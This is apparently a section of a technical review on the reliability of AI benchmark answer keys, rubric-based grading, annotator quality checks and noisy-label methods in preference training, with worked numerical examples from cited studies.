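Experts found even more errors in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined questions from six of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by specialists. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of that exam's 202 text-only physics questions on every attempt. Physicists traced 86 of these failures to a wrong reference answer or a defective question, four to the grading software and only eight to the model.

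Some defects were easy to miss. A question in another test, CritPt, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, though the answers differ by a factor of four. Other errors came from grading software, which in PHYBench gave no credit for P/(3√6) even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

After the team removed the 86 defective questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing questions that a model always fails will raise its score. The physicists also did not review questions where the model's answer matched the key, and some of those keys may be wrong. The corrected score could therefore be too high.

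The team's review of CMT-Benchmark, a 50-question test on the physics of materials, avoids this problem. Experts examined every question, repaired 29 and discarded only one. With the same grading method, the model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

Answer keys outside physics also contain errors. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong.

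Even when experts prepare a new test carefully, they make mistakes that a strong model's answers can expose. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a leading expert in its field up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, using web search and its own computer programs. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case.

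When a model is more accurate than the experts who write the answer key, a mismatch usually means the key is wrong. Suppose the experts are right on 94% of problems, the model is right on 98%, and their errors are independent. In about three quarters of the cases where their answers differ, the model is right and the experts are wrong, so most of the answers marked wrong by an evaluator who trusts the key will be correct.

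Rechecking only the mismatches does not catch mistakes that an expert and a model both make. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. After the tests, Chandra and colleagues also found that two problems had not fully specified their conventions, so they accepted more than one answer to each.

### What checklists can settle

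Rubrics can nearly eliminate disagreement between graders by replacing a general question about quality with many narrow ones. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test created at Google DeepMind, with 200 professional tasks and an average of 71 criteria per task. In one of the accompanying public examples, a model has to report which council buildings in Nottingham suit rooftop solar panels, and the rubric has 62 criteria.

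For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently graded the same piece of work, and any two agreed on 99.8% of the criteria. Singh and colleagues calculated agreement with GDPval's formula, which here gives the share of matching verdicts because each criterion has only two possible verdicts. An automated grader's verdicts matched the experts' 96.2% of the time.

The team expected nearly unanimous agreement because the criteria concern facts, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance. The study also included only criteria that the rubric's author had weighted at least 3 out of 5. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often experts would agree on which of two reports is better, a question on which GDPval's graders reached 71% agreement.

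Much of the judgement has moved to the expert who writes the rubric and decides what to check, what counts as correct and how much each item matters. Each MKA task took three to eight hours, including collecting the files, producing a model answer and writing the criteria. At $150 an hour, 200 tasks would cost between $90,000 and $240,000, not counting a second expert's review. But the developer pays this once, whereas GDPval's human comparisons cost about $297,000 for every new model.

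Rubrics work less well when the right answer is a matter of judgement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business school cases. One question asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture. A grader can use a rubric to check whether the answer considers staff morale, but less easily to judge whether its recommendation is wise.

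To check the automated grading, Patel and colleagues asked three people who had graded business students to write their own rubrics and score the models' answers. The graders often gave the same answer different amounts of credit. All three scored only ten answers in common, so the size of their disagreement is uncertain. Experts may agree on whether an answer meets a criterion but disagree on whether the criterion belongs in the rubric.

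How good a model looks also depends on the scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 49.6% of questions. An instructor who wants a good first draft would be pleased with the average, but a manager who needs a complete analysis would worry that about half the answers missed at least one criterion.

A rubric can also miss mistakes its author did not anticipate. Patel and colleagues point out that their grading does not include a check for false or unsupported statements outside the listed criteria. A report could meet 19 of 20 criteria and score 95% despite citing a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. A person comparing it with another report might notice the false claim and reject the report at once.

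Appearance is another quality that a rubric may neglect. Singh and colleagues graded Gemini 4 Carbon on GDPval's tasks using rubrics instead of human comparisons. The model scored 88% whether or not it could view images, including images of its own finished pages. They concluded that the tasks' important information was in text and spreadsheets. But the rubrics may also have placed little weight on layout. Layout mattered to the human graders in 2025, when formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost to professionals.

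### When checking takes longer than the work

GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times as fast as a professional, in roughly four and a half minutes. An expert then needed 109 minutes to judge the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, reviewing its work and redoing the task if the work was not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time,

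where w is the model's win rate. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for a professional working alone. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12. With GPT-4o, the professional would have finished sooner without the model.

A better model saves more time, but review time limits the gain. Even if every piece of work were good enough, producing and reviewing it at these speeds would take about 113 minutes, so the professional would work only 3.6 times as fast. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the grader who took 109 minutes to review the work was new to the task, and someone who knows the project could review it faster. The estimate also leaves out the time that companies already spend reviewing human work.

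Scientific research may be shifting in the same way. When AI speeds up early stages such as proposing hypotheses, the bottleneck can move to later ones such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

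Some ideas may remain untested for lack of laboratory equipment rather than human judgement, so a shortage of human checkers is only part of this bottleneck. Theoretical physics needs no laboratory, which makes it easier to compare the cost of a model's answer with that of an expert's. Running GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 for each of Chandra's problems. An expert who took an eight-hour day to work out the reference answer would cost $1,200 at $150 an hour, about 500 times as much, and the answer might still be wrong.

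## Can noisy labels be corrected, weighted or collected better?

Developers can reduce the harm from random labelling errors by monitoring annotators, trusting some more than others, or adjusting the training loss. When most annotators make the same mistake, these remedies work much less well and can make the labels worse.

### Choosing annotators and checking their work

OpenAI screened its InstructGPT annotators before hiring them. In its early work, Anthropic filtered much less and banned only a few workers whose data was very poor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recounts that Anthropic hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. This was a reasonable way to handle random errors. Screening by agreement has the drawback of favouring people who think like the screener.

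A hiring test cannot show whether an annotator is still paying attention weeks later. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check this. In its model, an annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random, and the developer wants to estimate η.

The usual way to find careless annotators is an audit, in which an expert labels some of the comparisons an annotator has labeled and the developer counts how often they agree. Audits work poorly when careful people often disagree. On comparisons that split careful people 80 to 20, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who is careful only 80% of the time agrees 64% of the time. An audit needs about 1,300 comparisons to have an 80% chance of catching the less careful annotator and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the careful one.

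Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even an auditor who knew exactly how the population would split on every comparison would need 100 to 500 audits per annotator on three of four public datasets. The fourth contained mostly clear-cut comparisons and needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a developer who can afford that many audits could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

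Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice. The chance that an annotator gives the same answer both times is

½ + ½ · η(1 − δ),

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator changes their answer. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of their answers, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. About 65 repeated comparisons can tell them apart, and no expert is needed.

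However, annotators can be consistent without being accurate. Someone who always picks the longer response passes a repeated-question check perfectly, while an attentive person with no stable opinion on the question may fail it. Annotators might also notice the repeats.

Questions with known answers test annotators' accuracy more directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need clear answers and should look like the others that annotators see. They suggest choosing the comparisons a reward model is most certain about and having experts check them. On most of the six preference datasets they used, the reward model they tried matched the human label over 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions with known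 answers.

They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Some test questions were ordinary comparisons with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". With both types, people who got every test question right were more accurate on the other comparisons. The difference was larger for the ordinary comparisons, so these were better for identifying good annotators.

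Easy questions mainly test attention. An annotator can pass all of them and still miss a subtle error in a proof. Using a reward model to choose the questions also risks building in the model's biases, so an expert should look for cases where the model is confident but wrong.

### Paying for quality

A developer can tie pay to any of these checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The annotator in their model dislikes effort and financial risk, and chooses how careful to be after seeing the contract. They measured how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe the annotator's care directly. With n checked answers, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

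bonus: 1 / √(I · n · log n)

steady pay: 1 / (I · n),

where I measures how much each check reveals. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall by a factor of 2.3 with a bonus and 4 with steady pay. They proved that no other contract can improve on the rate for steady pay.

The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to the threshold. When more checks make the test more precise, an annotator can save effort by aiming closer to the pass mark. The annotator therefore still risks missing the bonus through bad luck, and the developer has to pay extra to make that risk acceptable. With steady pay, a few unlucky checks cost the annotator little.

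Earlier theory favoured bonuses but assumed that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. The newer result describes what happens as the number of checks grows, so it doesn't settle which contract is better with only 30 checks. It is also a theorem about an idealised annotator, and real people may respond differently.

The type of check can matter as much as the contract. In the earlier example, with an annotator who is careful 90% of the time, the paper's formula for I gives 0.14 for an expert audit and 2.4 for a repeated comparison. For setting pay, one repeated comparison is therefore as useful as about 16 audits.

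### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

After collecting labels, a developer can estimate which annotators to trust by comparing their answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each annotator's accuracy together. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the answers from the accuracies and the accuracies from the answers.

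Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 44, and on the remaining 56, one person disagrees with the other two.

1. The method starts by treating the majority vote as correct. By that standard, Ana is right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Cal 70%.
2. It then works out how likely each majority verdict is to be right. When Ana disagrees with the others, Ben's accuracy gives odds of 6.1 to 1 in favour of the majority and Cal's gives 2.3 to 1, while Ana's gives 7.3 to 1 against. Combined, the odds are 6.1 × 2.3 / 7.3, or about 2 to 1, so the majority has a 66% chance of being right.
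3. It re-estimates everyone's accuracy, giving each person partial credit for uncertain answers. Ana now scores 86%, Ben 84% and Cal 63%.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing, at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

| Who disagrees | Comparisons | Chance the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana | 12 | 66% | 40% |
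| Ben | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Cal | 30 | 95% | 96% |

The final estimates favour Ana even when both of the others disagree with her. This raises the expected accuracy of the combined labels only from about 88% to 90%. A developer could have got the same labels by hiring Ana alone, but nobody knew beforehand that she was the best of the three.

The method uses the agreement rate of each pair. Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana and Cal 58%, and Ben and Cal 56%. If their errors are independent and they usually beat chance, these three rates determine each person's accuracy. The simpler formula for converting agreement to accuracy used only one agreement rate, so it had to assume that all three were equally accurate.

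Two labellers provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate how accurate each labeller is, so the developer needs other evidence. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method to combine labels from two AI classifiers, and started the estimates from 400 human labels that it treated as correct.

The full method estimates how often each annotator gives each possible label when a particular answer is true, which reveals habits such as declaring too many ties. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how easy each item is. In GLAD, the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness.

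### Building reliability into training

Most public preference datasets have one label per comparison, so annotators cannot be checked against one another directly. RE-PO, short for robust enhanced policy optimisation, gets around this by using the policy being trained as a second opinion. Cao and colleagues estimate the chance that a label is correct as

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)],

where p is the policy's estimate that the chosen response is better, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. If p is 20% and the annotator is 90% reliable, w is 69%, and the label still counts mostly as given. If the annotator is only 60% reliable, w is 27%, and training leans towards the opposite label. The method then updates each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

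*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses datasets with several labels per comparison. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), runs the Dawid-Skene procedure before training, drops comparisons it classifies as ties, and gives more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, so with equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 vote still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one.

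Both teams added their methods to DPO and variants such as SimPO and IPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI evaluator compares a model's answers with reference answers.

| Method added | Preference data | Model and training method | Win rate without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral 7B, DPO | 28.5% → 35.5% |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3 8B, DPO | 40.8% → 44.1% |
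| RE-PO | MultiPref | Mistral 7B, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama 3 8B, DPO | 36.7% → 41.1% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama 3 8B, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% |

MultiPref is the best test of whether estimating annotators' reliability helps, because it identifies its 227 human annotators. The UltraFeedback-based data does not, so Cao and colleagues treated all its labels as coming from one annotator. Their largest gain on that data was 7 points, but it was only 1.6 to 4.9 points with other starting reliabilities or update speeds. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that makes the model less confident in every label, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method.

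RGPO's largest gain was nearly 12 points, with SimPO training on HelpSteer2. Llama's win rate ended up 10 points above the 30.3% it had before any preference training. But HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators either. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, so we can't tell from that result how much it helps to know which people are reliable.

On MultiPref, dropping the comparisons that annotators were least confident about raised Llama's win rate with DPO by 0.5 points, compared with 2.8 for RGPO. Reliability estimation without the extra weighting gave 1.9 points, so most of RGPO's gain came from choosing better labels. The reliability estimates were poor for annotators who had labelled only a few comparisons, and some of these annotators looked very unreliable only because there was too little data about them.

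### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the share of labels that are flipped, it can correct the loss without finding out which ones. Let L be the loss for the true label and L′ the loss for the reverse. Chowdhury and colleagues use

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · (loss for the observed label) − e · (loss for the reversed label)] / (1 − 2e),

where e is the flip rate. The observed label is correct with probability 1 − e, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e). With probability e the label is flipped, and L and L′ change places. The average is

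{(1 − e)[(1 − e)L − eL′] + e[(1 − e)L′ − eL]} / (1 − 2e).

The L′ terms cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²]L / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the average is L, the loss that clean labels would give.

For example, if the better response scores one point higher, L is 0.31 and L′ is 1.31. At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss is −0.19 for a correct label and 1.81 for a flipped one. The average corrected loss is then 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, which equals L.

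The correction removes the bias but does not restore the information lost to the flips. At a 45% flip rate, the same two losses become −4.2 and 5.8. Their expected value is still 0.31, but it takes many labels for the average to get close to that. At 50%, the formula divides by zero.

A wrong guess also distorts the result. If the developer assumes a flip rate of a when the true rate is e, the learned preference is too weak or too strong by a factor of

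(1 − 2e) / (1 − 2a),

measured from an even split. With a true rate of 25% and a guess of 10%, a 90% preference looks like 75%. With a guess of 35%, a 70% preference looks like 83%, and a 90% preference looks like 117%. No finite score gap fits a preference above 100%, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Guessing too low is therefore safer, because it only leaves some of the original shrinkage in place.

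Even with the right error rate e, a large model might memorise individual labels. The ordinary loss has almost no gradient on a comparison once the model fits it confidently, but the corrected loss always adds a gradient of e / (1 − 2e) towards the label. The gradients from right and wrong labels balance when averaged over many similar comparisons, but a single memorised comparison has no opposing gradient to balance its own.

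Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. Plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The true rate of flipped labels in Anthropic's dialogues was unknown, so they assumed 10%. Training Llama-2-7B on these dialogues produced a win-rate gain of 46% with plain DPO and 51% with the correction.

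Later tests were less favourable. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback prompts, the corrected loss did slightly worse than plain DPO with Mistral and 3.5 points worse with Llama. One possible reason is that real labelling errors are not spread evenly across comparisons.

*When Human Preferences Flip* tested uneven errors by flipping labels according to features such as response length. With 40% of labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained with the fixed-rate correction chose the better response 47.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO. A fixed correction fails here because the labels on the affected comparisons are reliably wrong, and it magnifies their influence. The paper's method estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison and reached 70.8%. The test favoured this method because it looked for errors using response length, one of the features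 that determined the flips. Without artificial flips, its win rate was about the same as plain DPO's.

### What filters throw away

A developer can instead discard suspicious labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that filtering helped with a moderate threshold, but a strict one discarded too much data.

Filtering labels is riskiest when it relies on a model that is less accurate than the annotators. If annotators are right on 70 of 100 hard comparisons and the model is right on 40, with independent errors, dropping every label that contradicts the model would remove 42 correct labels and 12 wrong ones. Only 28 of the remaining 46 labels would be correct, so accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%.

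Filters can also remove minority judgements. Pan and colleagues compare each label with those on similar prompts and responses, and leave out the ones that fit worst. If most annotators approve of a joke and a few find it demeaning, the labels from those few may look like errors. The same can happen to the label of a nurse who is the only one to notice that generally sound advice is dangerous for a particular patient.

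Their method handled artificial errors well. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the reward model explained 77% of the variation in the true labels with the method and 64% without it. The method worked best when the share of labels it kept roughly matched the share that were correct, but developers usually don't know how many labels are correct. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

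They also tried it with Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and prediction error fell by about a quarter at every size. In their main experiments, though, the language model only supplied a fixed representation of the text, and a small network learned the scores. The tests that trained a policy with RE-PO, RGPO or the corrected losses used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may cope better with noise on their own, which could shrink the gains.

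### When the careful annotator looks unreliable

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it can fail when they share a bias. Suppose four annotators always choose the more confident response, which is the better one in 70 of 100 comparisons, while a fifth checks the facts and is always right. The majority vote always matches the four, so the method wrongly rates them 100% accurate and the fifth 70%. Repeating the estimate with annotators weighted by these ratings doesn't correct the error, because the four always agree and still outweigh the fifth.

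RE-PO can make the same mistake if the policy already favours confident answers. If it gives Dana's choice a 20% chance of being right and rates her 70% reliable, w is 37%, and training gives more weight to the opposite preference than to hers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as correct, although they did not observe this in their experiments.

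An expert who looks up the facts can expose the problem. In a random sample of 50 of these comparisons, Dana would disagree with the others on about 15, and the expert would side with her on all of them. At $150 a comparison, checking all 50 would cost $7,500. The sample has to include hard cases, because all five may agree on the comparisons with the most obvious answers. The expert must also be free of the bias, since one who prefers confident answers would mark Dana wrong too.

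## Can the same result be reached with fewer human labels?

In simulation, a developer who collects comparisons throughout training and chooses them carefully needs about a tenth as many labels. The reduction is probably smaller with real annotators, because the comparisons a reward model would learn most from are often the ones people judge least reliably.

### Why many labels are wasted

A label adds little information when the reward model already predicts it. Suppose the reward model is 99% sure which response is better in each of 1,000 pairs, and is right about 990 of them. Annotators who err 18% of the time will contradict it about 186 times. The annotator will be wrong in about 178 of those cases and the reward model in only about 8, and the developer can't tell which 8.

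Some labels go out of date as the policy trains, because a reward model fitted to the policy's early responses can score its later ones inaccurately. Offline collection has this weakness because the developer gathers every label before training the policy. Online collection avoids it by gathering comparisons of the current policy's responses during training.

### A tenth of the labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how many labels could be saved. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways, using up to 200,000 prompts on subjects such as coding, science and summarising. Each prompt produced one label, a choice between two responses.

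| Method | Who writes the responses | When training happens | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels | A random pair |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest round | From scratch, after every 25,600 labels | A random pair |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | A random pair from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The most informative pair from 16 responses |

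To find the most informative pair, the team added 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. Each head estimates the chance that one response beats another. Part of every head is a random function that stays fixed, and the rest is trained so that the whole head fits the labels. The heads' estimates should therefore converge for familiar kinds of response but still differ for unfamiliar ones. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair for which the estimates vary most.

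If half the heads give response A a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is closer. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero, and there is no point in collecting a label because the heads all predict a coin toss. For a prompt to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

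Online training had a problem of its own. Earlier algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and the usual remedies, such as lowering the learning rate, cost performance. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that adjusts the policy. For a response Y compared with Y′, the signal becomes

P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε.

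Without ε, the signals for the two responses cancel. If Y has a 70% chance of winning, the policy gets +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. A likely reason for the collapse is that making Y′ less probable doesn't determine which responses become more probable, and some of that probability may go to nonsense. Adding ε makes each push towards a response slightly stronger than the matching push away from the other.

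The team scored each policy by its win rate against the original Gemma model on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. Earlier studies of active exploration, on a narrower range of prompts, had reported needing two to five times fewer labels.

At $3.75 a label, 180,000 fewer labels would save $675,000. But collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, so the method needs each batch labeled quickly. If 64 annotators work at once and take five minutes per label, the rounds take 26 hours. If a vendor delivered one batch a week, they would take six years, so a developer would have to use much larger batches and accept comparisons that are more out of date.

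### What the simulated annotator leaves out

All the labels in this experiment were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and the program then picked one at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The labels therefore contained plenty of random error, especially on pairs with similar scores. But they lacked the errors people make when they get tired, change their standards halfway through or overlook a mistake in a long text. They also reflected one set of preferences, whereas a real workforce has many.

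Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be hard to learn, as human preferences may be. This makes the tenfold reduction in labels more convincing as evidence about learning from a complicated but consistent judge. However, the reward model used the same Bradley-Terry formula that generated the labels, an advantage it would not have with real annotators.

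The simulator also scored the final policies. If it overrates some style of answer, a policy that learned to produce that style would count as an improvement, and the more efficient algorithm would probably learn that style from fewer labels.

The paper's most quoted figure, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

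where a and b are constants for that method. Extending the curves, they predict that information-directed exploration with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. The offline curve has to run 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 labels actually used.

Small errors in the curves can greatly change the estimated saving over that distance. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. Offline training might level off well before that. Then even a billion labels would not be enough to match exploration, and the saving could not be expressed as a multiple.

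### More data of which kind?

Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?* by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) as evidence that current methods gain little from much more preference data. But the benefit that levelled off in that study came from adding prompts for training the policy, and these need no human labels. With over 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly and then hardly moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

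Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and used them to pick the best of 64 answers. Accuracy rose almost linearly as they added questions. For the same amount of data, new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

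Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may be limiting the policy's performance. That would fit the DeepMind result, since fresh comparisons of the policy's latest responses can correct those errors, while adding prompts leaves the reward model unchanged.

### Which comparison to ask about

Once labels come from the current policy, choosing among them carefully brings a less certain benefit. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, worked out how to put every pair in the right order with as few labels as possible. Standard methods ask about the pair whose score gap is least precisely known. But if the gap is somewhere between 2 and 6, the order is already settled, whereas a gap between −0.2 and 0.4 could go either way. Their simplest rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

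half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

The first pair scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the second scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the second gets the label. Zhao and Jun proved that this method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If d unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1, except one with a small gap ε, the standard approach needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

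On Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, the rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random choice. The test trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. In a separate simulation, always requesting a label for the closest pair worked badly because the close pairs resembled one another, so their labels gave the model little information about the other pairs.

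*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection over random choice in models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with online DPO on labels from AI evaluators. Active selection took about 20 times as long per round, though a developer paying experts for each label might accept that. It also seemed to prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the evaluators, because some runs collapsed, but it hardly changed with active selection.

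The selection rule may explain the disappointing result. It first chose prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, and then the pair of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. The model predicts the winner of that pair most confidently, so its label should add the least information. Both conditions in the study used fresh responses, so the study is not evidence against online collection.

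Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, showed how much the rule matters, using simulated robots and error-free labels. One of their rules maximises

information gain = H(average p) − average H(p),

where p is each sampled reward model's estimate that the first option wins, and H is the binary entropy. If half the models say 90% and half say 10%, the gain is 0.53 bits. If they all say 50%, it is zero. With this rule, active selection beat random choice for all five methods of estimating uncertainty. With a rule that looked only at H(average p), which is 1 bit in both cases, the two best methods did no better than random.

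Zhou and Biyik then tried crowdsourced human labels. None of the methods learned these preferences well, and active selection no longer beat random choice with any method. They suspect this happened because the crowd held several conflicting preferences, while the methods assume a single annotator.

### Pairs that people cannot judge either

Response pairs that are hard for a reward model to rank may be hard for people to rank for the same reason. If so, selecting these pairs for labeling collects most labels where human judgments are least reliable.

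Judging by their agreement rates, OpenAI's researchers erred on about 11% of easier pairs of summaries and 23% of pairs from the same policy. If the reward model is 90% sure which summary in an easier pair is better, a label adds 0.20 bits of information. If it gives each summary a 50% chance, a label would add 0.50 bits at the same 11% error rate, but only 0.22 bits at 23%. The saving in labels from choosing uncertain pairs therefore falls from a factor of 2.5 to 1.1. Above an error rate of about 25%, a label on the uncertain pair adds less information than one on the easier pair.

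*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare chatbot responses to their own questions, then judge the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. The team still trained its reward model only on the clear preferences, which is nearly the opposite of asking people about uncertain pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality.

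A bias that labelers share is also most likely to reverse the result when two responses are close in quality. With a true score gap of 0.1, careful labelers choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 labels to put its lead two standard errors above zero. If a preference for longer answers moves 3% of all the votes from the better response to the worse one, the worse response will get the majority.

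Liu and colleagues show that expert audits of annotators are also harder when the choice is close. The audit needs about 1,300 comparisons when careful people split 80 to 20, and about 120,000 when they split 60 to 40.

Annotators can help by stating how strongly they prefer a response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) requires a larger reward gap for stronger preferences and adjusts how sharply the loss responds on each prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best version of the method beat ordinary DPO in 65% and 68% of comparisons on two test sets, as scored by a reward model. That version also corrected for response length, so the stated strengths may account for only part of the gain.

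### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

A developer can also use a few human labels to generate many artificial ones. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on a language model's internal activations as it read preferred and rejected responses. They trained the probe on 500 human-labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and then trained the language model on those.

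On HH-RLHF, the probe matched the human label only 57–62% of the time. Even so, with DPO, four of the five models trained on the probe's labels beat versions trained directly on the 500 human labels. All but Gemma 3 4B also beat versions trained on 1,000 human labels, but all five lost to versions trained on 2,500. An AI evaluator judged these comparisons, and a small human check on other comparisons in the study found the same general pattern.

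The formula for random errors predicts nearly the same crossover. A label that is right 60% of the time is worth (1 − 2 × 0.4)², or 0.04, of a correct label, so 50,000 of them are worth about 2,000 correct labels. At accuracies of 57% and 62%, they are worth about 1,000 and 2,900. The match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes independent errors and the probe's errors follow a rule.

Galatolo and Beloucif also report that with IPO, a variant of DPO, training on the probe's labels sometimes works better than training on all 50,000 original ones. But IPO seems to be a poor test of label quality, because on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another preference dataset, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels at all five sizes.

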